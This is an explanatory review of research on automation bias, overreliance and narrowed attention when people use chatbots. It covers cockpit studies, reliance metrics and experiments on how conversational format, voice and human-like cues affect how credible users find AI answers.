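# Automation bias and narrowed attention in conversational AI use

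## Automation bias, over-trust and narrowed attention: what the terms mean and how they are measured

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. The term dates from the 1990s, when psychologists studied pilots and students who worked with computerised flight aids. Researchers now use it for people who ask chatbots questions. A chatbot, or conversational AI, is a system that users converse with in ordinary language. Most chatbots today run on a large language model (LLM), a system trained on text to produce text.

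Chatbots give wrong answers in the same fluent prose as right ones, and people often accept the wrong ones without looking further. There are at least two possible explanations. Any aid that is usually right gives its users a reason to stop checking, whatever its form. The conversational form may also make people less likely to check, through the turn-taking, the use of "I" or the confident tone. A study that only shows people following a chatbot's errors can't distinguish between these explanations. That requires a study that varies the interface while keeping the answers the same. Most of the terms and measures for such a study are older than today's chatbots.

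### Automation bias in the cockpit

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, two psychologists who did their research with NASA, defined automation bias as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The heuristic, or rule of thumb, is roughly that if the display shows a fire, there is a fire. This definition concerns how a person reaches a decision, but recent usage is looser. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, describe automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations, without specifying how the person comes to do so. The difference can matter because someone who reads every instrument carefully, misjudges them and sides with the computer has over-relied on it but has still searched for evidence.

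Automation bias leads to errors of omission and commission. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not point it out. In a commission error, a person acts on the machine's wrong advice, either without checking it or despite evidence against it. For example, a driver makes an omission error by failing to notice a closed road because the navigation system didn't show the closure. A driver who follows the system's directions the wrong way down a one-way street, despite the sign, makes a commission error.

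*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had a computerised aid with people who had none. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half of the students had a monitoring aid, a scripted display rather than a language model, that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid was not completely reliable but that the gauges and the map were always accurate. Of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, gave no prompt for 6 and gave a wrong directive on 6.

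The unaided students missed 3% of the six events that the aid failed to announce, while the aided students missed 41%. Because both groups faced the same events, the difference in these omission errors shows an effect of having the aid. When the aid gave a wrong directive, its users followed it 65% of the time, although the gauges or the map on the same screen contradicted it. Only one student never did so, and 23% did so all six times. This 65% commission rate has no comparison group because the unaided students received no directives, and Skitka treats it as a baseline.

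Over all 100 events, the aided participants outperformed the unaided ones, as a breakdown of the averages in Skitka's report shows. The abstract of the 1999 paper states that the unaided participants did better, which is true of the events on which the aid failed.

| Events | Number | Correct responses, with aid | Correct responses, without aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid correct | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
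| Aid gave no prompt | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Aid gave a wrong directive | 6 | 2.08 | 6 (no directive to follow) |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

With the aid, users gave about eleven more correct responses where it worked and about six fewer where it failed. The bottom row alone shows that the aid improved performance, but it does not show the automation bias.

In a second experiment, Skitka tested ways to reduce the errors. She had 144 students fly alone or in pairs, gave them one of three kinds of training, and for half of them added the word "Verify" to each of the aid's directives. On average, participants made 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of six. Neither figure was affected by a second crew member, the word "Verify", or training which insisted that participants must verify every directive. Only training that explained the two errors and how people come to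 make them had an effect. Commission errors fell to 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but omission errors did not change. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that experts show it as well as novices. Skitka's result is consistent with that conclusion if "prevent" means eliminate rather than just reduce.

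### Over-trust, overreliance and complacency

Over-trust means believing a system is more accurate or capable than it is. Researchers usually measure this attitude with a questionnaire. Overreliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong, a behaviour that researchers measure as a rate. Skitka's first experiment suggests that people can overrely on a system without over-trusting it. The aid was right about 94% of the time, both in announcing events and in its directives. The students put both figures at about 82% on average, yet they still followed its errors. Students who felt more strongly that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and waypoints tended to make more commission errors. The correlation was .66, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

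Professional pilots showed a similar gap between opinion and action. *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), an article in the trade magazine Aviation Today, describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a cockpit display showed a false engine-fire message. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other indicators of a fire. Nearly all of the pilots shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots indicated that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer.

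*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' answers on a scale of trust and intended reliance with how often they then followed the AI's recommendation. The correlation was .425, so attitudes accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. The two are related, but a trust questionnaire is no substitute for observing what people do. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that people may accept advice despite reservations about the system it comes from. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, list motives for relying on a system that have little to do with trust, such as saving time and reducing workload.

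Complacency is an older term from aviation for poor monitoring. People detect fewer malfunctions when a machine runs a process than when they run it by hand. Complacency concerns supervision over time, whereas automation bias concerns decisions for which the machine supplies a cue. An omission error could reasonably be classed as either, and Parasuraman and Manzey treat the two as overlapping phenomena in which attention plays the central part.

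Reliance is not in itself a fault, and Skitka's students were right to follow the aid on 88 of the 100 events. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, call reliance appropriate when a person can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and acts on the difference. This is a demanding standard. Suppose a source is right 95 times in 100, checking an answer takes ten minutes, and a mistake does almost no harm. A person who accepts every answer is behaving sensibly but still overrelies on the source five times in 100. An overreliance rate therefore measures how often people accept wrong answers. Whether they were careless also depends on how much effort checking would have taken and what was at stake.

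### Narrowed attention

Overreliance concerns the answer a person ends up with, whereas narrowed attention means attending to less than the task needs while reaching that answer. For example, a woman asks a chatbot which painkiller she can take with her blood-pressure tablets, and the reply names one and links to a leaflet.

- If she does not open the leaflet, she has done less checking of the evidence at hand.
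- If she asks nothing further and consults neither a pharmacist nor another site, she has used fewer questions and sources.
- If she weighs only the painkiller that the reply named, she has considered fewer alternatives.

These can occur separately. She might read the leaflet closely and never wonder whether another drug would suit her better, or compare five drugs while relying on the same chatbot for all of them. Researchers can therefore measure checking by recording whether people open the sources and how long they stay there, breadth of search by counting questions and distinct sources, and consideration of alternatives by counting the distinct options a person names or compares. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend tracking clicks on sources and follow-up questions alongside the usual measures of reliance, reasoning that little checking combined with much reliance may signal a problem even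 when the answers happen to be right.

Attention is narrowed only if a person examines less than the task needs. Someone who finds a train time in one step instead of ten has looked at fewer pages and lost nothing. A drop in clicks or questions is therefore evidence of narrowed attention only if the missing ones would have been useful. To establish that, an experimenter needs an independent standard, such as an error that the unopened source would have revealed.

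### The measures

The two basic rates need only the advice, the correct answer and the user's final decision:

Overreliance = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers

Underreliance = right answers rejected ÷ all right answers

Each rate needs its own denominator. Some studies instead report how often users agree with the system overall (the agreement fraction). This combines the system's right and wrong answers, so it cannot distinguish good judgment from obedience.

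Where the answer is a number, researchers use the weight of advice, the share of the distance to the advice that the user travels:

Weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

Suppose a user guesses that a town has 40,000 inhabitants, the chatbot says 60,000, and the user settles on 55,000. The weight of advice is 15,000 ÷ 20,000, or 0.75. A value of 0 means the user ignored the advice, and 1 means the user adopted it. The weight of advice measures how far the advice moved the user's estimate, whether or not the estimate became more accurate. It is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice.

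All of this leaves a difficulty with questions that have a right answer. When a user ends up with the chatbot's wrong answer, the user may have given up a correct belief for it, or may have held the same mistaken belief all along. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask for an answer before the advice and another after it, and count only the cases in which one party was right at the start and the other wrong:

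Relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice

Relative self-reliance = right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

A perfect user scores 100% on both measures. A user who always follows the AI's advice scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and a user who never follows it scores the reverse.

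Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance need to be reported together, because either ratio alone can make a type of explanation look like a plain success or a plain failure. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared several ways of explaining an AI's advice. Explanations that contained examples raised relative AI reliance by 0.3 to 32.9% compared with explanations that listed features, and lowered relative self-reliance by 1.0 to 24.6% compared with no explanation. Both intervals are wide, but the pattern is that people adopted more of the AI's right answers and gave up more of their own right answers.

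Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found little agreement on what to report. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, thirteen overreliance, eight underreliance, ten relative AI reliance and nine relative self-reliance. Twenty recruited novices, mostly crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI. Twenty had participants answer before seeing the advice, as Schemmer and colleagues' ratios require. But researchers also test this step as a remedy for overreliance, called cognitive forcing. Because the procedure already makes participants think, overreliance rates in a typical experiment may well be lower than among people at home who simply ask the AI.

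### A hundred questions

Suppose a chatbot answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. A user accepts 76 of the 80 right answers and 16 of the 20 wrong ones. She replaces the four right answers she rejects with wrong ones, and corrects two of the four wrong answers she rejects. Her overreliance is 16 ÷ 20, or 80%, and her underreliance is 4 ÷ 80, or 5%. Her final accuracy is (76 + 2) ÷ 100, or 78%.

If she would have scored 60% alone, the chatbot has helped her a great deal, but she has still done slightly worse than the chatbot. A user who accepted every answer unread would match the chatbot's 80%, with an overreliance of 100%, and would rank above her on accuracy even though she sometimes checks.

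The reason is visible once one writes accuracy out. Let *c* be the chatbot's accuracy, *u* and *o* the rates of underreliance and overreliance, and *s* the share of rejected wrong answers that the user then solves:

Final accuracy = *c* × (1 − *u*) + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *o*) × *s*

In this example, total accuracy is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.78. Overreliance affects only the second term, where its effect is scaled down by the chatbot's error rate and the user's own skill. If she halved her overreliance to 40%, her accuracy would rise by only four points. If she kept the same habits but used a chatbot that is right on 95 questions, her accuracy would rise to about 91%. Total accuracy therefore hides automation bias, and hides more of it as the system improves.

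Now suppose that she had written down her own answer to each question first. One possible set of results looks like this.

| Her first answer | Chatbot | Her final answer | Questions | Classification by Schemmer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 50 | Not counted |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 26 | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 4 | Incorrect self-reliance |
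| Right | Wrong | Right | 2 | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong (the chatbot's) | 8 | Incorrect AI reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong (the chatbot's) | 8 | Not counted |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong (her own) | 2 | Not counted |

Her relative AI reliance is 26 ÷ 30, or 87%, and her relative self-reliance is 2 ÷ 10, or 20%. She usually accepts the chatbot's correction when she is wrong, but she also usually gives up a correct answer when the chatbot disagrees. The table also shows that the chatbot changed only eight of her answers from right to wrong. She accepted eight other wrong answers from it, but she had already been wrong on those questions. Her overreliance of 80% is therefore a fair measure of her lack of checking but overstates the harm.

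Published rates also need care because they depend on the formula used. Raees and Papangelis define overreliance as the number of correct first answers that users changed to wrong ones after advice, divided by the number of cases in which user and system initially disagreed. Assuming she and the system never gave the same wrong answer, the table contains 50 disagreements, and her overreliance on this definition is 8 ÷ 50, or 16%, whereas another formula gives 80% for the same behaviour.

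In experiments, an overall score for appropriate reliance can rise even when people get no better at detecting wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared AI advice with and without natural-language explanations, for two ways of presenting the advice. The explanations raised the overall score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and by 3.8 in the other. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and in 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

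### When the aid converses

Skitka's aid gave one instruction at a time about events that the gauges and the map displayed with perfect accuracy, and every response was either right or wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the standard measures were built for such conditions and fail in conversations with an LLM.

Reliance is also difficult to measure when a chatbot replies in open-ended text. A reply may be sound in four sentences and false in the fifth, or may give arguments for two options and recommend neither. If a user adopts an argument but ignores the recommendation, it is unclear whether she relied on the chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of a reply remains in the user's finished text, at the level of sentences and paragraphs. They also note that reliance can build up over a conversation, since an early suggestion may shape the user's later questions.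 A user who works out her question with the chatbot does not have the kind of first answer that Schemmer and colleagues' measure requires.

Omission errors are also harder to count with chatbots. In the simulator, a missed event was a gauge in the red with no button pressed. When a chatbot leaves a drug interaction out of its reply and the user never thinks of it, nothing records the omission, so the researcher has to decide what a complete reply would have contained. Commission errors are easier to count, because researchers can plant false statements and see who accepts them. The few LLM experiments that Ibrahim and colleagues cite at this point have people judge factual statements true or false, and the old formulas still work for that task.

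Chatbots also take questions on any subject. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* observes that for personal and moral advice there may be no single correct answer, in which case nobody can count "all wrong answers" to use as the denominator. Ibrahim and colleagues would then look at outcomes, such as whether the user reached her goal, if necessary weeks later. This seems sensible, but a bad outcome can follow good advice, which makes it hard to distinguish overreliance from bad luck.

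Finally, a chatbot has no fixed reliability figure. Skitka's students used one aid on one kind of task for 100 events and still misjudged its accuracy by about 12 points. A chatbot user may ask about a tax form today and a rash tomorrow, and the system's accuracy on one is a poor guide to its accuracy on the other. Over-trust in the flight aid could be defined as believing it was more than 94% accurate, but a definition for a chatbot must also specify which questions it covers.

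The suspicion that conversation itself encourages belief goes back to ELIZA, a program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966. It picked key words out of what people typed and turned their sentences into questions, as a psychotherapist might. Weizenbaum was alarmed to find that people confided in it, including his secretary, who had watched him build it but still asked him to leave the room. This was the first sign that even very simple dialogue can be enough to win people's trust, but the anecdote includes no comparison, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the dialogue and how much from the novelty of a computer that answered at all.

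## The same answer as a conversation and as a page of text

The ELIZA anecdote doesn't compare a conversation with a page of text. That comparison is hard to make because the two differ in several ways at once. In a conversation, the user and the system take turns, and the reply fits the user's question, whereas an encyclopedia article covers a subject for all readers. The user also hears from one source, whereas a search would return several documents whose authors may disagree.

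Users think the form matters. In an interview published by Penn State, the media researcher S. Shyam Sundar said that research participants liked being able to have a human conversation with ChatGPT, and that this increased their trust in it. But people are often mistaken about why they believe something, so their account is only a hypothesis to test.

### How a conversation might lead to belief

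One proposal, from Sundar, is that a chatbot's answer seems made for the user because it is "hyper-specific to your particular question" (quoted in McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). Someone who reads a general article about back pain has to work out whether it applies to her, and may notice a mistake while doing so. A reply about her own symptoms spares her that work.

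Another explanation is that the exchange feels social. *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) cites the philosopher Paul Grice's rule that speakers in a conversation try to say what is true. Listeners count on this, and may continue to do so when the speaker is a program. Psychologists call the sense of dealing with an intelligent being "social presence" and measure it with a questionnaire.

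The remaining proposal concerns the machine heuristic, a rule of thumb about machines as a class. *Machine heuristic* (2024) presents a seven-item scale for measuring how strongly a person holds it, along with six sets of labels that people attach to machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. Thinking of something as a machine can therefore raise or lower trust in it. The favourable view is that machines are objective and accurate, and the unfavourable view is that they are mechanical and cannot make subjective judgments or detect emotions. A system that chats easily does not fit the unfavourable view. On this account, people believe a chatbot more because a reservation about machines has faded, even though they have learned nothing about its accuracy.

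### Identical words in different frames

Anderl and colleagues tested the effect of format on British adults, 556 in one experiment and 666 in another. Participants received answers to general-knowledge questions, such as what appendicitis is and how many people died when the Titanic sank. One group read the answers as Wikipedia text. A second group watched screen recordings in which a user asked ChatGPT (the March 2023 version) a question and the answer appeared as if ChatGPT were typing it. A third group heard the answers from Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. The researchers wrote the answers themselves and kept the content the same in all three formats.

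Half of the answers each person received were accurate, and the others contained two to four errors. Some errors were contradictions that a careful reader could catch without knowing the subject. For example, the answer about meeting a wolf recommended making loud noises to avoid being noticed.

Participants rated answers from the conversational systems as more credible than answers presented as static text. Format accounted for about 11% of the variation in credibility ratings not explained by other factors in the first experiment, and about 3% in the second. Both figures cover all three formats, so they include any effect of listening instead of reading. When only typed chat and static text were compared, readers of the chat were about as good as readers of the static text at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones in the first experiment (*p* = .21), but worse in the second (*p*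 = .03).

In the second experiment, half of the participants saw a generic chatbot, voice assistant or encyclopedia, and the results were the same, so the brand names were not responsible. When Anderl and colleagues asked how trustworthy the sources were in general, participants rated encyclopedias highest, even though they found the chatbot's information more credible. It is hard to explain this by over-trust in chatbots, since that should have shown up in the general question.

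A more recent experiment, *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, gives clearer evidence on typed chat. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026) showed 405 people in Poland screenshots of four short health texts. Two correctly said that warm foot baths can help with a fever and that vitamin C does not prevent infections. The other two falsely said that drinking one's own urine is a treatment and that 80% of people with high blood pressure need no medication. Each participant saw all four texts in the same format, either online articles, ChatGPT conversations or discussion forum posts. The researchers matched the texts for length, structure and scope, and asked participants to rate their credibility from 1 to 5.

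| Format | True texts | False texts | Difference (as reported) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 0.99 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.53 |
| Discussion forum | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.37 |

The chat format raised the ratings of the false texts by 0.38 points, a little under half a standard deviation, and left those of the true texts unchanged. This cut the difference between true and false texts almost in half. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero had also predicted that the chat would seem more credible overall, but it did not. The false texts were still rated below the midpoint of the scale in every format. How often participants used chatbots was almost unrelated to how they rated the chat texts (a correlation of .01). The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the study used only two false texts and a sample that was 80% female and mostly young.

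Participants believed the forum's false texts even more than ChatGPT's, even though a forum presents posts from many people rather than answers from one AI. So a conversational setting can make false statements more credible without an AI or a single authoritative voice. But the three formats also differed in other ways, any of which could have affected the ratings. The forum page had voting buttons and a username that hinted at medical expertise, while the article had a photograph and share buttons.

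Participants in these experiments watched or read somebody else's conversation, so a feeling that the answer was made for them can hardly explain the results. Social presence is a better candidate explanation. Anderl and colleagues' participants rated it at 3.72 out of 7 for the typed chat and 2.49 for the static text in the first experiment, and at 3.53 and 2.56 in the second. Participants who felt more social presence also found the answers more credible.

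This is a correlation, because the researchers assigned people to formats but did not control how much social presence they felt. People who are inclined to believe things may also be inclined to sense an intelligent being. Accounting for social presence, enjoyment and ease of reading did not substantially shrink the direct effect of the format. Anderl and colleagues suggest that the positive and negative influences cancelled each other out. In *Trust by Interface* (2024), Sun, Liu and colleagues gave 16 people health answers from GPT-4 through a text chat, a smart speaker and a small robot. The text chat scored highest for trust, though only its lead over the robot was statistically significant. If social presence alone explained trust, one would expect the talking robot to score higher than the text chat.

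In Anderl and colleagues' first experiment, 44 of 600 recruits admitted looking up facts online, as did 50 of 716 in the second. The researchers excluded these people from the analysis, but first compared the formats and found no difference in how many had looked up facts. So few people had done so that only a large difference would have been visible. Participants also reported about the same mental effort in each format. The conversational format changed what people believed, but there was no sign that they had checked less or tried less hard.

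### A health assistant that gives false information

Neither experiment controlled for the supposed source, which was an AI for the chat and an encyclopedia or a website for the static text. *Chat but Verify* (Liao and Sundar, *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication*, 2026) removed this difference by making both versions an AI assistant.

They told 477 people online that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant chose one prompt from a prepared list and submitted it, and the assistant replied with false information. One reply, for instance, claimed that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. For some participants the assistant was highly conversational, for others much less so. Liao and Sundar crossed this difference with four verification conditions, which makes eight groups of about 60 people each:

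- a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect
- a button that participants had to click before they could go on
- the same kind of button, which they could click or ignore
- no verification at all

Participants then rated the highly conversational version of the assistant as more credible, even though what it told them was false. The abstract and Penn State's account of the study report the direction of this effect, but not its size or the model behind the assistant. The nearest guide to the size is the 0.38 points that Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero measured, which come from a different comparison.

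According to the abstract, conversational cues raised trust by keeping the unfavourable machine heuristic from becoming active. In an earlier conference abstract, Liao and Sundar describe the same design with the same 477 participants but attribute the effect to a stronger impression of social presence. The two accounts are compatible, since an assistant that seems more like a person presumably seems less like a machine. But if one set of data supports both, it cannot establish that either is the cause. The machine heuristic is also an odd explanation, because whether a system can detect emotions has little to do with whether ginger cures cancer. If people find the claim about ginger more believable once they stop thinking of the assistant as an unfeeling machine, they are using a general impression of it to settle a question of fact.

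McVerry reports that in the verification conditions, the warning icon alone had no effect, and trust fell only among participants who clicked a button. When clicking was optional, nearly half did. Checking may not have caused the drop in trust, since people who are already sceptical are more likely to check.

Suppose half of the participants would rate the assistant 6 out of 7 without a button, and the other half, who have doubts, would rate it 4. If researchers add an optional button, only the doubters click it, and clicking changes nobody's mind, the clickers will average 4 and the others 6. The button will appear to lower trust by two points even though it had no effect. Comparing everyone who was offered the button, whether or not they clicked, with everyone who was not would reveal this, because both groups average 5.

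Self-selection can't explain a difference between the required check and no check, because participants were assigned at random and everyone in the required condition had to click, whether they were trusting or doubtful. If ratings were lower in that condition than in the one without verification, the check lowered them. In the optional condition, self-selection could explain all of the difference between people who clicked and people who didn't. The abstract describes the effect of "acting on" the verification option without separating the two conditions, but confidence in the causal claim should depend only on the results for the required check.

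Two further points limit what one can infer about verification. First, the check let participants confirm whether evidence backed the assistant's reply. Learning that a claim has no support is a good reason to believe it less, so a fall in trust does not prove that the act of clicking makes people think. Second, the assistant gave only false information, so rejecting everything was always right, and general suspicion would look the same as good judgment. A tool that made people reject true answers as often as false ones would have produced the same result.

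### Explanations on a dashboard and in a chat

Credibility ratings measure what people think of a statement but not what they do with it. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) measured both, along with how well people understood the system. XAI, or explainable AI, is a set of methods for showing why a system made a particular prediction.

At Delft University of Technology, He and colleagues had 306 people judge ten loan applications. The participants first decided alone whether each applicant was creditworthy. They then saw the advice of an AI system that was right 70% of the time, and could change their answer. The conditions differed in how people could explore the reasons for the advice:

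- The control group received the advice without any explanation.
- A second group had a dashboard with five types of explanation, such as which features of the application had weighed most and what would have changed the prediction.
- A third group got the same five types from a simple chat, in which they picked questions from a menu.
- A fourth group used a version of that chat which also compared the AI's reasons with the ones the participant had given.
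- A fifth group could type any question to an agent that ran on GPT-4, which chose among the explanations and put them into its own words.

Users of the dashboard and the two menu-driven chats did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the system or how well they felt they understood it. According to the paper's abstract, the conversational interface led to better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard, but the hypothesis tests do not support this. He and colleagues also tested understanding more objectively, by comparing the three features participants named as most important with the AI's actual ranking. Users of the GPT-4 agent did significantly worse on this test than users of the dashboard or of either menu-driven chat.

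He and colleagues measured reliance with two metrics from Schemmer and colleagues, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. These are the first two columns of figures below. All figures are averages across participants.

| Interface | Wrong first answers corrected | Right first answers kept | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 35% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% |
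| Menu-driven chat | 60% | 23% | 67% |
| Menu-driven chat with the user's own reasons | 52% | 26% | 64% |
| GPT-4 agent | 48% | 11% | 63% |

Every kind of explanation made people give up more of their own right answers, and the dashboard alone produced most of that effect. Turning the dashboard into a menu-driven chat made no significant difference, but the GPT-4 agent did. Its users kept only 11% of their right answers when the advice was wrong, compared with 29% for dashboard users. As with Skitka's students, overreliance went up without over-trust. The agent's users did not trust the system more, and their trust scores on the questionnaire tended to be slightly lower than those of the other groups given explanations.

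They spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 34 for dashboard users, so they had not rushed, though they may have spent some of that time waiting for replies. He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people who have received a plausible explanation believe they understand more than they do. Their poor score on the AI's actual ranking fits this idea, but the researchers did not measure the illusion itself.

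The figure of 11% is based on few decisions. The AI was right on 70% of the ten cases and wrong on three, so each participant had at most three chances to defend a right answer against wrong advice. That is a reason to repeat the comparison with more cases on which the AI is wrong. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the conditions. He and colleagues added the GPT-4 agent as a follow-up that was not in their preregistered plan.

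### What the comparisons control

The four studies vary the conversational form in different ways, and each leaves something else free to vary with it.

| Study | Information | Supposed source | What participants did | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderl and colleagues | Identical | Chatbot, voice assistant or encyclopedia | Watched, listened or read | Rated credibility, admitted look-ups |
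| Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero | Same, with length matched | ChatGPT, article or forum | Read screenshots | Rated credibility |
| Liao and Sundar | False in both versions, with different conversational cues | AI assistant in both | Submitted one prepared prompt | Rated credibility, clicks to verify |
| He and colleagues | Same types of explanation; GPT-4 added its own wording | Same AI adviser throughout | Explored explanations and decided | Understanding, trust and decisions |

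Anderl and colleagues, like Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, kept the information the same but changed its source along with its form. Liao and Sundar kept the source the same but changed the assistant's manner. McVerry describes their more conversational version as "conversational or personable", so friendliness may explain part of the effect, and a chattier reply can easily be longer too. All three results point the same way, though a label effect could not account for Liao and Sundar's and friendlier wording could not account for the other two. It is therefore reasonable to think that the form itself makes false answers more credible.

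That conclusion concerns stated credibility. The closest to a clean test of behaviour is He and colleagues' comparison of the dashboard with the menu-driven chat, which showed no reliable difference. Picking questions from a menu is a limited form of conversation, though. The GPT-4 agent was more conversational, but it also changed the wording, length and choice of explanations, so it is unclear which of these differences led people to give up right answers. Liao and Sundar's optional button could also have tested whether fewer people click after a highly conversational reply, but their abstract reports only how clicking affected credibility.

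These studies hardly test whether tailored replies are more persuasive. Liao and Sundar's participants came closest to asking something, but they chose from a list. Anderl and colleagues expect conversation to have a larger effect when people hold a real one, since the sense of a social presence should also grow. The effect might instead shrink, because people tend to ask about things that matter to them and may read those answers more critically than one about the Titanic. Anderl and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Huschens and colleagues, in which participants found Wikipedia, ChatGPT and plain text equally credible when ChatGPT's conversational nature was less noticeable. This suggests that the cues have to be fairly prominent to have an effect.

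Conversation can also make people more critical of missing information. *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* compared conversations about a restaurant with a Yelp-style table, leaving out the restaurant's inspection grade in some versions. People reacted more negatively to the gap in the conversation than in the table, and were more likely to remember that something was missing. An unanswered question is harder to overlook than a blank cell. This could protect users from some omission errors if they or someone else in the conversation asked about the missing item, but not from a drug interaction that nobody thought to mention.

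The University of Oulu's *Research*, an announcement about a chatbot called Forty, reports that in a test with 65 people, those who talked to Forty gained more resistance to false health claims than those who read educational material or wrote essays. The content differed between conditions, so the test does not isolate the effect of form. Unlike an ordinary health assistant, Forty presents a common misconception, asks the user to argue against it and follows up with more questions, so the user has to reason before there is any answer to accept.

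## Human-like manner: first person, voice, warmth and agreement

Liao and Sundar's assistant may have seemed credible partly because of its friendly manner. A friendly manner and conversation are separate features. The menu-driven chat that He and colleagues used took turns with the user but had little or no personality, while a navigation system may have a name and a pleasant voice without holding a conversation.

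A human-like cue is a feature that suggests a person. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) list names, voices, faces, emotional language and the use of "I" as examples, and distinguish such cues from anthropomorphism, the attribution of human properties such as feelings or intentions to something that is not human. Designers supply the cues, but anthropomorphism takes place in the user's mind, so a cue may fail to make a chatbot seem human. Users may also doubt a chatbot that does seem human.

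### Social rules and computers

Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued in *The Media Equation* (1996) that people treat computers and other media much as they treat other people. In their theory, as summarised in *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024), people apply social rules to computers automatically and unconsciously, for instance by being polite to them or by applying gender stereotypes. If that is right, knowing that a chatbot is a program does little to prevent this. Someone who would find it rude to question a helpful stranger might also be reluctant to question a helpful chatbot.

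But people can be polite to a source without believing it, as when they thank a stranger for directions and still look at the map. Freire and colleagues also mention researchers who argue that people respond socially even to things they do not anthropomorphise. Amiot, Charoy and Dinet (2023), at the University of Lorraine, found in *Whom Do We Trust?* that people treat a supposed chatbot somewhat differently from a person.

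In one experiment, 48 people answered 20 questions about wilderness survival on a messaging platform, with an assistant who could give hints. The assistant was presented to half of them as Hugo, a researcher with a smiling profile picture, and to the other half as a chatbot called COCCO. An experimenter sent the messages in both conditions from the same script, without a chatbot or language model. On up to half of the questions, the assistant contradicted whatever answer the participant had given, sometimes with a hint, and let the participant reconsider.

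Participants were less sociable with COCCO than with Hugo. Their messages to COCCO averaged 2.1 words, compared with 4.7 for Hugo, and they justified their answers in 4 messages to COCCO and 75 to Hugo. They said goodbye to COCCO 4 times and to Hugo 39 times, though only Hugo had sent each participant a separate farewell. Yet they followed COCCO more, changing their answers after 63.7% of its contradictions and 31% of Hugo's. When the assistant contradicted them without any hint, they changed their answers 50% of the time with COCCO and 12.8% with Hugo.

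COCCO's greater influence counts against the idea that people relied on chatbots because they took them for people. The favourable machine heuristic fits the result better, since participants may have assumed that a program had the right answers stored. But the help differed slightly between the two. COCCO replied after 2 seconds on average and Hugo after 12, Hugo's wording varied more, and COCCO announced its hints in advance. The 200 or so contradictions in each group also involved only 24 people. Because the assistant contradicted right and wrong answers alike, these rates measure compliance rather than overreliance.

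Amiot and colleagues reject the possibility that COCCO's group thought the chatbot was being tested and that they were supposed to go along with it. Their reason is that the participants who followed COCCO most often also believed they had scored worse. This reason is weak, because an obliging participant might follow advice even while believing it to be bad.

The study compared a chatbot with a person. To test whether a chatbot has more influence when it is more human-like, researchers have to keep the label "chatbot" and vary the human-like cues.

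### "I", a name and a voice

Cohn and colleagues tested two human-like cues, a voice and the first person, with 2,165 adults in the United States. Each participant asked what appeared to be an LLM 20 prepared questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. The replies were also prepared. Some participants only read them, while others also heard a synthetic female voice speak them. The replies began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found" and were otherwise the same.

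The voice made the system seem more human, though by less than one point on a scale that went up to 25. Participants who heard it also rated individual answers as more accurate, with a larger than average effect for health questions and a smaller one for medication and careers. But the voice did not change how trustworthy they found the system overall, or how likely they said they were to check its answers against other sources.

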